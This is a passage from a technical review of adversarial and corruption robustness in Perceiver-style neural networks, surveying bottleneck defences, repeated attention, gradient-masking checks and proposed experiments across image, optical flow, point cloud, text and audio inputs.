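Adversarially training a Perceiver would take a lot of compute. Each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass, so two-step adversarial training takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Perceiver IO already needs about seven times as many operations per image as ViT-B/16, so training it for one two-step epoch on ImageNet would take as much compute as about 22 ordinary epochs of the ViT.

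The training recipe would also need care, because Perceivers rely on heavy augmentation to limit overfitting on ImageNet, and heavy augmentation from the start made adversarial training fail for DeiT-S and ConvNeXt. The obvious remedy would be to start from an ordinarily trained Perceiver, since the same approach worked for both ViTs and ConvNeXt.

Starting with CIFAR-10 would take less compute. Its images have 1,024 pixels, so each cross-attention would need one forty-ninth as many scores as on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues have also already published CIFAR-10 results for 20 other architectures trained under fixed settings. A fair test would need to include their L1 and L2 attacks, because a ranking based on the training attack alone would have placed ResNet near the top.

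## Does a small latent array or repeated attention protect a model?

A small latent array might protect a Perceiver if compressing the image removed the attacker's changes, and repeated attention might protect it if later passes over the image corrected earlier mistakes. Tests on models other than the Perceiver give little support to the compression argument. They give somewhat more support to repeated attention, mainly from an adversarially trained network that attends to a CNN's features several times.

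### The information-bottleneck argument

A classifier needs very little of the information in an image. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits. If a network kept only what it needed for the label, it might discard a faint perturbation along with everything else.

The information bottleneck turns this idea into a training objective. Write X for the image, Y for its label and Z for the network's internal representation. The mutual information I(Z, X) measures how much Z reveals about X. Training minimises

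−I(Z, Y) + β I(Z, X)

The first term rewards a representation that predicts the label. The second penalises all the information the representation retains about the image, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

Networks can't compute these terms exactly, so they minimise an upper bound. In one version, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in Z, then draws the number from the normal distribution they define. This randomness limits the information Z can carry, because two images are hard to tell apart if their means differ by much less than the standard deviation.

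A Perceiver has neither the penalty nor the noise. Its latent array has few elements, but the ImageNet model's 512 latents together hold about 3.5 times as many numbers as the image has colour values. The array therefore has room for the whole image, and nothing in training pushes the model to discard any of it.

Reading the image only once is more restrictive. Each latent receives a 261-number average over the pixels, so a single cross-attention passes on at most 512 × 261 = 133,632 numbers, slightly fewer than the image has colour values. If the attention weights stayed fixed, three of each latent's numbers would give the average red, green and blue of the pixels it reads, and the other 258 would describe only where those pixels lie. In practice the weights also depend on colour, so the position averages carry some information about the picture too. Some detail is still likely to be lost,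 especially in a model that reads the image only once.

Compression can remove most random noise and still let an attack through. For example, a network could reduce an image to the average of its 150,528 colour values. Random changes of size ε mostly cancel and move this average by only about ε/388, but an attacker who raises every value by ε moves it by the full ε. A white-box attacker can compute what a network keeps and use the whole perturbation budget to change it.

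### Information-bottleneck defences under stronger attacks

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, retested VIB and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which uses a tighter bound, and found that gradient masking had probably inflated earlier results for both. In those earlier tests, networks trained with CEB had appeared to withstand PGD better than adversarially trained networks, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

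They first trained VIB networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These networks were much more accurate than an ordinary one under the one-step fast gradient sign method. Some did better than chance at a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn every image solid grey, so the gradients evidently did not point to the most harmful changes. When they ran a 40-step PGD attack at a budget of 0.2 and increased the number of random restarts, accuracy fell to zero.

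On CIFAR-10, even some undefended networks scored higher under a 20-step PGD attack with one restart than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. Korshunova and colleagues then combined two versions of AutoAttack's PGD with an attack that targets many wrong classes in turn. This reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to 0%. The best CEB network kept 15.8%, but results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers could not determine whether CEB gives a real, smaller benefit. The loss around an image was so flat in places that even the strongest attack may have missed harmful changes.

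They also built a toy problem in which the ideal bottleneck would clearly help. Each example has two features. The sign of the first always gives the correct class, and it is usually hard to flip because the feature's size can be anything up to 10. The second has the correct sign only 90% of the time and never exceeds 1 in size. A classifier needs only the first feature, but the trained VIB classifier used the second anyway, so an attacker could fool it by shifting that feature by 1.

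Even perfect compression would not guarantee robustness, because the objective limits how much information Z holds but not how easily Z changes. A one-bit representation could still flip after a tiny change to the image. The objective also does not favor dropping the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, because those patterns help predict the label.

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) presents a later defence of this kind and checks it for gradient masking. The one-step attack did less damage than 20-step PGD, black-box attacks did less than white-box ones, and unlimited changes to the input reduced accuracy to chance or to zero. These checks are sensible but omit the many restarts that exposed VIB's weakness.

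### Interference in a narrow layer

Compression may also create weaknesses. Neural networks seem to represent many properties of an input, such as "has wheels", as directions in the space of their internal values. When a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so strengthening one property also changes others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied how attackers can exploit superposition.

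They began with an artificial task in which a linear network had to compress evidence for several classes into a few numbers. Write W for the matrix that compresses the input, and w₁ and w₂ for the directions from which the network reads the correct class and the attacker's class. For an L2 budget, the change that most increases the second class's score relative to the first is proportional to

Wᵀ(w₂ − w₁)

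The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). The table shows accuracy under attack as more classes share the same layer.

| Size of layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

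More classes also make the task harder, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network scored 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They varied its width from 10 numbers, one per class, down to 2. They tested each ViT on common corruptions and on PGD attacks at 2/255.

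| Width | Unaltered | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

Narrowing the layer did not reduce the damage from corruption, as it should have if compression filtered out noise. At every width, accuracy on corrupted images was 85% to 87% of accuracy on unaltered ones. Under attack, accuracy was 15% to 17% of that on unaltered images for the three wider layers and 20% for the narrowest, though the model with the narrowest layer classified even unaltered images poorly.

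The ViTs do not show the steep loss of robustness seen in the artificial task either, since even the widest layer gave little protection. The width mainly changed the form of the attack. For example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The directions of the class vectors predicted these side effects well at width 2 (correlation 0.89) but poorly at width 10 (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only cause.

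This narrow layer holds 2 to 10 numbers and comes after all 12 transformer layers, when the network has nearly finished classifying the image, whereas a Perceiver's latent array holds over half a million numbers and limits the image information entering the network. The original Perceiver's closest equivalent to the narrow layer is the averaged latent vector from which it computes class scores. It has 1,024 numbers for 1,000 classes, about one per class, like the widest layer in the table.

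Still, a network may not use all the dimensions it has. In ViTs with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. Stronger weight decay reduced that number to 6, and the class directions then predicted the attacks' side effects better, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79. A Perceiver could therefore have the same kind of interference even if its latents have many dimensions.

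### Compressible weights

Compression can also happen in a network's weights. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied weight matrices that are easy to compress because a few rows or directions dominate them. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. If a matrix has 100 singular values, all equal to 1, their squares add up to 100. If four equal singular values account for that whole total, each is 5, so the layer amplifies a perturbation in one of those four directions five times as much as before.

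To test whether this matters, the team used several training methods that make weights more compressible, and in some experiments held the overall size of the weights fixed. As compressibility rose, robust accuracy fell in fully connected networks, CNNs and a ViT on CIFAR-10, and in a fine-tuned CLIP tested on ImageNet. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall but did not remove the effect. Compressible networks were also easier to fool with one fixed pattern added to every image. Making the weights larger made ordinary attacks more successful but did not make the networks more vulnerable to a fixed pattern.

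These results do not apply directly to the number of latents, because a Perceiver with few latents can still have weight matrices that treat all directions equally. But they do show that compression is not safe in general. Barsbey and colleagues also cite work in which moderate sparsity improved robustness, so the effect may depend on the kind and degree of compression.

### A network that looks several times

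The case for repeated attention rests mainly on S3TA (soft, sequential, spatial, top-down attention), a model described in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019). It is loosely based on how people move their eyes over a scene.

1. A ResNet-152 processes the image once and produces a 28 × 28 grid of feature vectors. The model attaches Fourier position features to each one.
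2. A recurrent network keeps a state of 1,024 numbers, with learned starting values. A small network computes four queries from this state.
3. Each query attends to the grid and returns a weighted average of 2,080 numbers.
4. The recurrent network uses the four averages to update its state and then computes new queries.
5. After a set number of steps, the model computes the class scores from the state.

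Like S3TA, the original Perceiver starts from learned values and repeatedly reads the same input with queries that depend on what it has already read. But S3TA reads the output of a deep CNN instead of pixels, and its bottleneck is much tighter, with each step passing on 8,320 numbers from a grid of about 1.6 million.

Zoran and colleagues trained all their models adversarially on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. In their targeted attacks, the attacker picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the model choose it. The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks of increasing length. DENOISE is a CNN with extra layers that smooth its internal features.

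| Model | PGD steps in training | Unaltered | 10-step attack | 100-step attack | 1,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.7% | 53.5% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| S3TA, 2 looks | 10 | 72.3% | 55.1% | 40.1% | 34.0% |
| S3TA, 4 looks | 10 | 72.5% | 56.8% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| S3TA, 8 looks | 10 | 72.1% | 56.0% | 42.6% | 38.5% |
| S3TA, 16 looks | 10 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 44.2% | 38.7% |
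| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.6% | 53.3% | 39.6% | 36.2% |
| DENOISE | 30 | 66.0% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| S3TA, 16 looks | 30 | 64.6% | 55.1% | 47.2% | 46.1% |

The S3TA models trained with 10 PGD steps give the clearest evidence because they have the same number of parameters and differ mainly in the number of looks. Under the longest attack, increasing the looks from two to four raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, but increasing them from four to sixteen added only 0.7. Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which more looks help against stronger attacks, though most of the gain in these models came by the fourth look.

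The comparison with ResNet-152 is harder to interpret because S3TA's ResNet produces a finer grid than the 7 × 7 grid of a standard ResNet, which may account for part of the gain. With 30-step training, S3TA's lead over DENOISE was also much smaller than its lead over ResNet-152.

These figures are better than they would be against an attacker who accepts any wrong answer, because the attacks had a random target. The team preferred targeted attacks because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap two similar breeds of dog. Under untargeted attacks of 200 steps at 16/255, the strongest S3TA model scored 9.8%, DENOISE 7.5% and ResNet-152 6.3%. At 4/255, S3TA scored 46.8%, about the same as a CNN trained to make its loss closer to linear around each image (47.0%).

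Repeated attention did not stop attacks from redirecting the model's queries. In one example, the attacker altered an image to make the model classify it as a bloodhound. Some queries moved from the main object to branches in the background, which now looked slightly like a dog. Other queries stayed on the object through all 16 attention steps, yet the model still gave the wrong answer. Since each query depends on what the model read in earlier steps, an early mistake can also direct later queries to the wrong place.

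### How repetition and randomness can mask gradients

In a model that reads its input many times, the gradient passes back through every later step to reach an early one. If each step halves the gradient, the first of 16 readings contributes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times less to the gradient than the last. PGD would then mostly search for changes to the input that disrupt the later readings, and might miss an easy way to disrupt the first. A Perceiver with eight cross-attentions could have the same problem, although its layers add their results to their inputs, which helps keep gradients from shrinking.

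Zoran and colleagues checked for gradient masking in several ways. They attacked 1,000 images with SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at randomly shifted copies of the image. S3TA scored 59.6%, well above its score under PGD, so this test showed no sign that PGD's gradients were useless. The loss also changed smoothly around the images they plotted. In a 1,000-step attack, using 100 random restarts instead of one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and increasing the number of steps to 10,000 lowered it no further.

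Changing how the attack used its gradients mattered far more. The team replaced PGD's fixed steps with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step using earlier gradients. The table compares 250-step targeted attacks on the models trained with 30 PGD steps.

| Model | PGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 37.6% | 26.4% |
| DENOISE | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| S3TA, 16 looks | 46.7% | 36.8% |

PGD overestimated the accuracy of all three models by about 10 to 11 points, even though adding steps and restarts had suggested that the attack was near its limit. S3TA stayed ahead, so the ranking is more credible than the figures. AutoAttack did not exist when the team ran these tests, and they acknowledge that PGD may not be the best attack for a sequential model.

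If a network adds noise to its own calculations, each gradient is partly random, and successive attack steps may undo one another. An attacker can reduce this noise by averaging several gradients at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EoT). Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is +1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient has the correct sign only 58% of the time, but the average of 25 has the correct sign 84% of the time.

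Popovic and colleagues used EoT to test a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. Under 10-step PGD, adding one version of the noise appeared to raise its accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy was 44.5%, lower than without the noise. A DeiT-S on all 1,000 classes showed the same pattern. Its accuracy was 27.2% without the noise, 31.1% with it, and 25.9% when the attack averaged five gradients.

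An attack on a standard Perceiver would need to try several optimisers and losses, and to check whether the gradient through the first cross-attention to the input is too weak. It would not need expectation over transformation (EoT), because the model has no random component after training.

### Feeding a ViT's answer back

*RecViT* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2024) runs a ViT on the same image repeatedly. The final state of the learned element that a ViT uses for classification becomes the starting element of the next pass, so the network processes the patches again with the result of the previous pass available. It can do this two, three or four times without extra parameters.

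The passes can also receive different versions of the image. In the most robust variant, the network processes a blurred copy first and the clear image last. To measure how much the blur contributed, the team trained an ordinary ViT on blurred images and averaged its outputs over the same set of copies.

RecViT was tested on images altered by PGD attacks on three CNNs (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG), using only the images that fooled all three. The table gives average accuracy with two passes on photographs of cat and dog breeds and on CIFAR-10.

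| Model | Pets, unaltered | Pets, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 88.8% | 10.7% | 97.6% | 45.8% |
| ViT, blurred copies | 86.2% | 18.2% | 97.5% | 51.0% |
| RecViT, blurred copies, trained on its last answer | 87.0% | 18.9% | 97.4% | 43.9% |
| RecViT, blurred copies, trained on both answers | 85.3% | 20.5% | 96.5% | 67.7% |

Repeating the pass is not enough by itself. On the pet photographs, blur accounts for most of the improvement, and RecViT without blur reached only 13.1%. On CIFAR-10, feeding the answer back helped a lot when training rewarded both answers, but not when it rewarded only the last one.

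Pócoš and colleagues report a larger gain, about 18 percentage points, on the pet photographs. That figure comes from the best three of 15 training runs, which they selected by accuracy on the test images. Results on this dataset varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points for the version trained on its last answer.

All the attacks were transfer attacks, which the team chose to avoid favouring either the ViT or RecViT. Weak gradients in RecViT could not have made them less effective, but they don't test how RecViT would do against a direct attack. Perturbations made for CNNs contain a lot of fine detail, which blur removes. A white-box attacker could compute gradients through the blur and both passes, and would probably find smoother patterns that the blur doesn't remove.

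### Feedback with random silencing

In *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) tested feedback in small recurrent CNNs. Each network had three convolutional layers and processed an image for ten time steps. Half of the networks also had a feedback connection from the top layer to the bottom one, and the team matched the number of parameters in the two designs. They trained each design with and without dropout, which randomly silenced units with a probability of one half during training. They trained several networks of each kind so that the comparison would not depend on a single set of starting weights.

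On images with random noise, feedback helped networks trained with dropout but hurt those trained without it. Under the fast gradient sign method, with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.05 (about 3/255 to 13/255), the combination of feedback and dropout again did best as the attacks grew stronger, but feedback also helped without dropout at the larger budgets. The team's summary that feedback works only together with dropout fits the noise results better than the adversarial ones.

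The adversarial evidence is weak because it relies on a one-step attack, which can give a very misleading ranking of models, as it did in the tests by Mahmood and colleagues. Such an attack may be especially weak against a network with ten time steps. If the random silencing stays on while the attacker computes gradients, the attack also needs to average those gradients over many random samples (expectation over transformation, or EoT).

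Greco and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the networks' activity occupied and concluded that feedback, combined with dropout, confines it to fewer. They think this compression explains their result because it keeps the activity stable when the image is noisy. Barsbey and colleagues found that concentrating a network's weights in a few directions made it easier to fool. These findings are compatible because activity can occupy few dimensions without the network amplifying changes along them. For a Perceiver, the number of dimensions its latents use would therefore matter less than how far a small change to the image can move the latents.

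## What has been measured on Perceivers themselves?

There is very little direct evidence about how Perceivers respond to altered or unusual inputs, and no known result comes from an adversarial attack. The original Perceiver paper has no adversarial or corruption test, even in its appendices, and the main experiments on Perceiver IO used unaltered inputs. The closest result comes from a test on unusual images, which compared Perceiver IO with a related design but not with a CNN or a ViT.

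### Cartoons, sculptures and origami

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Attentive Circuits*, trained Perceiver IO on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 photographs. They tested it on Tiny-ImageNet-R, about 12,000 pictures that show some of the same objects in forms such as cartoons, sculptures, origami and embroidery. Accuracy was 58.9% on Tiny-ImageNet and 17.6% on Tiny-ImageNet-R.

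The drop is large, but without a CNN or ViT for comparison, it doesn't show that Perceivers are unusually fragile. The unusual pictures also cover only 64 of the classes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. In addition, convolutional layers first reduced each image to an 8 × 8 grid, so this Perceiver IO's cross-attention received only 64 elements instead of the raw pixels.

The experiment is more informative about which changes to a Perceiver might help. A neural attentive circuit (NAC) replaces the latents with modules. Each module has a code, a learned vector that adjusts its calculations, and a signature, another vector that determines which modules it is likely to exchange information with. In a Perceiver, every latent can read from every other. With certain settings a NAC behaves like Perceiver IO, so the team could start from those settings and add the NAC's features one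 at a time.

| Model | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiver IO | 58.89% | 17.57% |
| with a code for each latent | 58.91% | 18.01% |
| with fixed, sparse connections as well | 58.31% | 18.50% |
| NAC, a few modules with many connections | 60.76% | 19.52% |
| NAC, tight groups joined in a ring | 60.54% | 20.03% |

With 12,000 test images, each figure in the last column has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, so the first two steps could be due to chance. The total gain of 2.5 points is less likely to be, although the comparison doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The best model got four out of five unusual images wrong.

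Sparse connections might also limit an attack, because a corrupted latent could pass its error to fewer others, but this experiment did not test that. A NAC draws its connections at random. If it still does so after training, an attacker has to average gradients over many draws.

Rahaman and colleagues also removed modules from trained models without retraining them. A NAC could lose more than 80% of its modules without losing much accuracy, whereas Perceiver IO was much more sensitive to losing latents. This test damaged the model rather than the input, but it is relevant to how many latents an attacker would have to capture. If the answer depends on most of the latents, disrupting a minority of them may be enough to change it. Capturing a latent could do more harm than removing it, because a captured latent can contribute evidence for the wrong class.

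### Attacks on rival optical flow networks

Optical flow is the task on which Perceiver IO came closest to the best specialised networks, and researchers have attacked several of those networks. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, placed an adversarial patch covering 2.1% of the image at the same position in both video frames. The table gives the average error in pixels on KITTI, a dataset of real driving scenes, with the patch in the most damaging position.

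| Network | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 |
| SPyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 |

Without an attack, PWC-Net and RAFT have higher errors in this table than in the Perceiver IO comparison, probably because the training data differed. Adding Perceiver IO's published error to the table would therefore not give a fair comparison.

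Only FlowNetC failed badly. It is almost identical to FlowNetS but has a correlation layer that matches regions between the two frames. To check whether this layer was responsible, the team ran the network on attacked frames and replaced the output of one layer at a time with what that layer produces for a harmless patch of random noise. With the attack patch in random positions, the error was 25.95 before any replacement. It fell to 12.67 when they replaced the correlation layer's output and rose slightly, to 28.36, when they replaced the output of a layer that bypasses it.

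Schrodi and colleagues attribute the failure to repetition within the patch. A striped pattern matches itself in many places, and FlowNetC compares features that each cover only 31 × 31 pixels, too small an area to extend beyond the patch. A striped patch drawn by hand, without optimisation, raised the worst-case error to 46.12. They then built a version whose features cover a larger area before the correlation layer and trained it with a newer method. Its error with the same stripes was 13.08.

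Perceiver IO has no correlation layer, and each of its latents can read both frames in full, so it doesn't necessarily share this weakness. But patch attacks on the object detector DETR showed that global attention has a weakness too. Perceiver IO's input format also gives a single pixel a lot of influence. Each input element contains a 3 × 3 square of pixels, so altering one pixel changes up to nine elements. It also changes up to nine output queries, because the flow decoder builds them from the same features.

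Attacks that alter the whole image were more successful. Schrodi and colleagues found that a white-box attacker could steer the networks towards any chosen pattern of movement. In *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) developed a stronger attack of this kind and ranked five networks (FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWCNet, RAFT and GMA). They report that the most accurate networks were particularly vulnerable. Perceiver IO was also among the most accurate in 2021, which is a reason to test it, but its design is too different to assume the same result.

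Their measure of robustness would work for a Perceiver too. If fᵢ is the movement that the network predicts for pixel i before the attack and f̌ᵢ its prediction afterwards, the score for an image of I pixels is

(1/I) Σᵢ ‖f̌ᵢ − fᵢ‖₂

and a lower score means a more robust network. The attacker may change the two frames by an L2 norm of at most ε₂√(2IC), where C is the number of colour channels. The square root makes the budget independent of image size, so ε₂ = 0.01 always allows a typical change of 1% of the colour range. For Perceiver IO's frames of 368 × 496 pixels, that is an L2 norm of about 10.5.

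The score compares the new prediction with the old one, not with the true movement, so a network doesn't look fragile merely because it was inaccurate to begin with. But a network that always predicted no movement would get a perfect score, so a test should report accuracy as well. Schmalfuss and colleagues keep the two measures separate for other reasons. Accuracy and robustness probably hinder each other, and nobody knows the true movement in the altered frames.

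### Moving the points in a point cloud

In a photograph, an attacker can change a pixel's colour but not its position features. The points in ModelNet40, which come from 3D computer models of objects, have no colour. Their coordinates are the whole input, so moving a point changes everything the Perceiver receives about it. With 64 frequencies per dimension, a point's three coordinates determine 3 × (2 × 64 + 1) = 387 position features.

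Some of these numbers are very sensitive to small changes in a point's position. The fastest wave in the Perceiver's encoding for point clouds has a frequency of 1,120, so moving a point by 1/1,120 along one axis reverses the wave's sign. That distance is less than 0.05% of the coordinate range, which runs from −1 to 1. An attacker could therefore change the input vector substantially while leaving the shape almost unchanged.

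Training probably reduces this danger. Jaegle and colleagues multiplied each point's position by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01. This can shift a coordinate of 0.5 by up to 0.005, enough to take the fastest wave through more than five half-cycles. The fastest waves are therefore nearly random for such points during training, and the network should learn to ignore them. Points near the centre hardly move, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

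None of this replaces testing with an attack, in which an attacker would choose the worst movement for each of the roughly 2,000 points. Any comparison with another network would also have to use the same augmentation for both. Rahaman and colleagues cite an accuracy of 85.7% for the original Perceiver and 77.4% for a Perceiver IO trained with less augmentation, and they expect the original would have done about as well as Perceiver IO under the same conditions.

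### Spelling errors in tokens and bytes

A tokenizer typically stores a common word such as "restaurant" as a single token. If someone types "resturant", the tokenizer splits it into fragments, perhaps "rest", "ur" and "ant". The model then doesn't receive the vector it learned for the correct word, whereas a model that reads bytes still receives nine of the ten letters.

Perceiver IO adds a learned position vector to each byte, so some typing errors change its input much more than others. Typing "restairant" for "restaurant" changes only one of the 2,048 input elements. Leaving out a letter moves all the later bytes forward by one place. If the missing letter was byte 100, up to 1,948 positions now hold a different byte. Replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same has a similar effect, because the Cyrillic letter takes two bytes. Most words appear at many positions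 in the training data, so a shift may do little harm.

Jaegle and colleagues plotted the first cross-attention of a byte-level Perceiver IO on a short joke. Some attention patterns picked out a few exact positions, others covered positions at regular intervals, and a third kind followed the content, mostly capital letters and punctuation. A missing letter would change which characters the first two kinds read, while the third would still pick out the same characters. But an attacker might be able to influence the third kind without misspelling a word, by adding or removing capitals and punctuation. The plots show only where the model reads, not how much its answer depends on each pattern.

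Testing a model on random typing errors is very different from testing it on errors chosen by an attacker. A text of 2,048 bytes allows 2,048 × 255 = 522,240 single-byte substitutions, though many would produce invalid characters. Suppose that only one in a thousand changes the model's answer. A random substitution would then almost never change the answer, but an attacker would have more than 500 that do. PGD can't find them directly because bytes are discrete, but the attacker can use the gradient to estimate which substitutions are most harmful and then try those.

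Accuracy on clean text is weak evidence about either kind of error. Rahaman and colleagues tested models on judging whether unaltered text was positive or negative, and Perceiver IO scored 66.5% from raw bytes while an ordinary transformer scored 65.4%. The byte models that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested were much better than token models at manipulating the letters in words. This shows that the byte models had learned spelling, but such a model could still misread a misspelled word.

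The Perceiver IO paper provides two models that are almost ideal for measuring the effect of reading bytes instead of tokens, since they are similar in size and scored almost the same on the GLUE language tasks. Testing both on text with the same random and adversarially chosen errors would show whether reading bytes makes a model more robust. Testing BERT as well could show whether the latent array makes a difference.

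### A first test with existing image models

The easiest image test would use existing weights. Rahaman and colleagues used official weights for a Perceiver IO with 82.1% accuracy on ImageNet. One could test these on ImageNet-C, which requires only predictions, not gradients, on 75 corrupted versions of each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a companion set, ImageNet-P, to measure whether a model's prediction stays the same as an image changes slightly. One could then run AutoAttack on the same weights and on a published CNN and ViT of similar accuracy.

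However, those official weights are for the version with a convolutional input layer, so the result would not apply to a Perceiver that reads pixels directly. The three models would also have been trained differently, so such a test could detect a large difference but not its cause.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many criteria, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to an accuracy below 0.1. It therefore used weaker attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD. These separate the models' scores but risk favoring models whose gradients are less useful to an attacker. Running AutoAttack at several smaller attack budgets would also separate the scores, without that risk.

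Measurements by different teams are also hard to combine. Even for six of the strongest CIFAR-10 defences, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies up to 4.6 percentage points below the published ones. A gap of that size between a Perceiver and a CNN would be weak evidence of a difference in robustness unless the same team had attacked both in the same way.

### Training models for a fair comparison

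Explaining a difference in robustness would require training a Perceiver, a ViT and a CNN with similar numbers of parameters on the same images, with the same augmentation. The optimiser and learning-rate schedule are harder to match. Jaegle and colleagues found the Perceiver easier to train with LAMB, an optimiser designed for transformers, than with the usual optimiser for CNNs. For Perceiver IO, they also had to leave out the standard warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, because it often stopped the model from learning. A shared training recipe could put one model at a disadvantage, so a careful study would report results both with a shared recipe and with the best recipe for each model.

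The models being compared should also have similar accuracy on unaltered images. If they don't, as with Fourier features and learned positions, the study can limit the comparison to images that both models classify correctly before the attack. Each comparison in the table changes mainly one part of the design.

| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| ViT with patches and ViT with single pixels | Patches |
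| ViT with single pixels and Perceiver | Latent bottleneck |
| Perceiver with Fourier features and with learned positions | Knowledge of the image's layout |
| Perceiver IO with and without a convolutional layer | Convolution at the input |
| One reading of the image and eight | Repeated cross-attention |
| 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 latents | Size of the latent array |

The Perceiver is well suited to the last of these comparisons. Every cross-attention covers the full image, so changing the number of latents doesn't change the receptive field, whereas removing layers from a CNN usually shrinks it. In small-scale tests on ImageNet, Jaegle and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the number of latents, but rose with the width of each latent only up to a point, after which the model overfitted. Experiments should therefore vary the two separately.

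That pair of comparisons would have to use small images, such as those in CIFAR-10 or a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, because the ViT with single-pixel tokens would need too much computation for self-attention over 50,176 pixels. Small images would also make adversarial training feasible. The study should include it for every model and test the trained models against attacks that the training did not use.

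### Separating the two routes

The method that Schrodi and colleagues used on FlowNetC could show whether an attack works through the values or through the attention weights, at least in a Perceiver with a single cross-attention:

1. Attack an image with the ordinary loss and keep it if the label changes.
2. Run the attacked image through the model again, but in the cross-attention use the attention weights from the original image. If the correct label returns, the attack needed the change in attention.
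3. Do the opposite, with the original values and the attacked attention weights. If the correct label returns, the attack needed the change in values.
4. Repeat all this with a loss that rewards capturing attention, since an ordinary attack may miss that route.

If the correct label returns in both steps 2 and 3, the attack needed both routes. If the label stays wrong in both, either change was enough by itself.

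The study should run these steps both for small changes to the whole image and for patches, because whether ViTs or CNNs were more robust depended on the kind of attack. It should also search for the most effective patch position separately for each model, since a fixed position chosen for attacking a ViT could make the Perceiver look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that an adversarial patch worked better across several of a ViT's own patches than exactly over one, while Gu and colleagues had more success with exact alignment than with random positions.

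Checks for gradient masking matter more than usual here because nobody knows how useful a Perceiver's gradients are to an attacker. Besides AutoAttack, the study would need transfer attacks from the other models, many random restarts, and perturbations large enough that every model should fail. If a Perceiver still classified images correctly under perturbations that large, it would almost certainly be masking its gradients.

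The number of test images also limits what the study could detect. If two models each have a robust accuracy of about 40% and their results are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 percentage points with 1,000 images and 1 point with 5,000. The gaps between well-matched ViTs and CNNs after adversarial training were often only one to three points, so 1,000 images would be too few. Each design would also need several training runs, because adding test images doesn't reduce the variation caused by random starting weights.

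### The same test on sound

On audio, the Perceiver can be compared with CNNs of similar accuracy without new training methods. Using only the sound in AudioSet, it scored within one point of two CNNs that Jaegle and colleagues list, a ResNet-50 and the version of CNN-14 with plainer training. An attacker would alter the waveform, so for models that take a spectrogram, the gradient must also pass through the spectrogram calculation. The attack should target the Perceiver's average over all 16 pieces of a clip, because a change that fools the model on one piece may not affect the result for the whole clip.

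## How robust are multimodal models that combine several inputs?

An attacker can fool most multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, by altering the image alone. OpenFlamingo, one of several models with a Perceiver-style latent array, failed almost completely when attackers changed each colour value by at most one level. The most effective remedy so far is an adversarially trained image encoder. Nobody appears to have attacked otherwise identical models with and without a latent array, so the array's effect on robustness is unknown.

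### From image features to a few tokens

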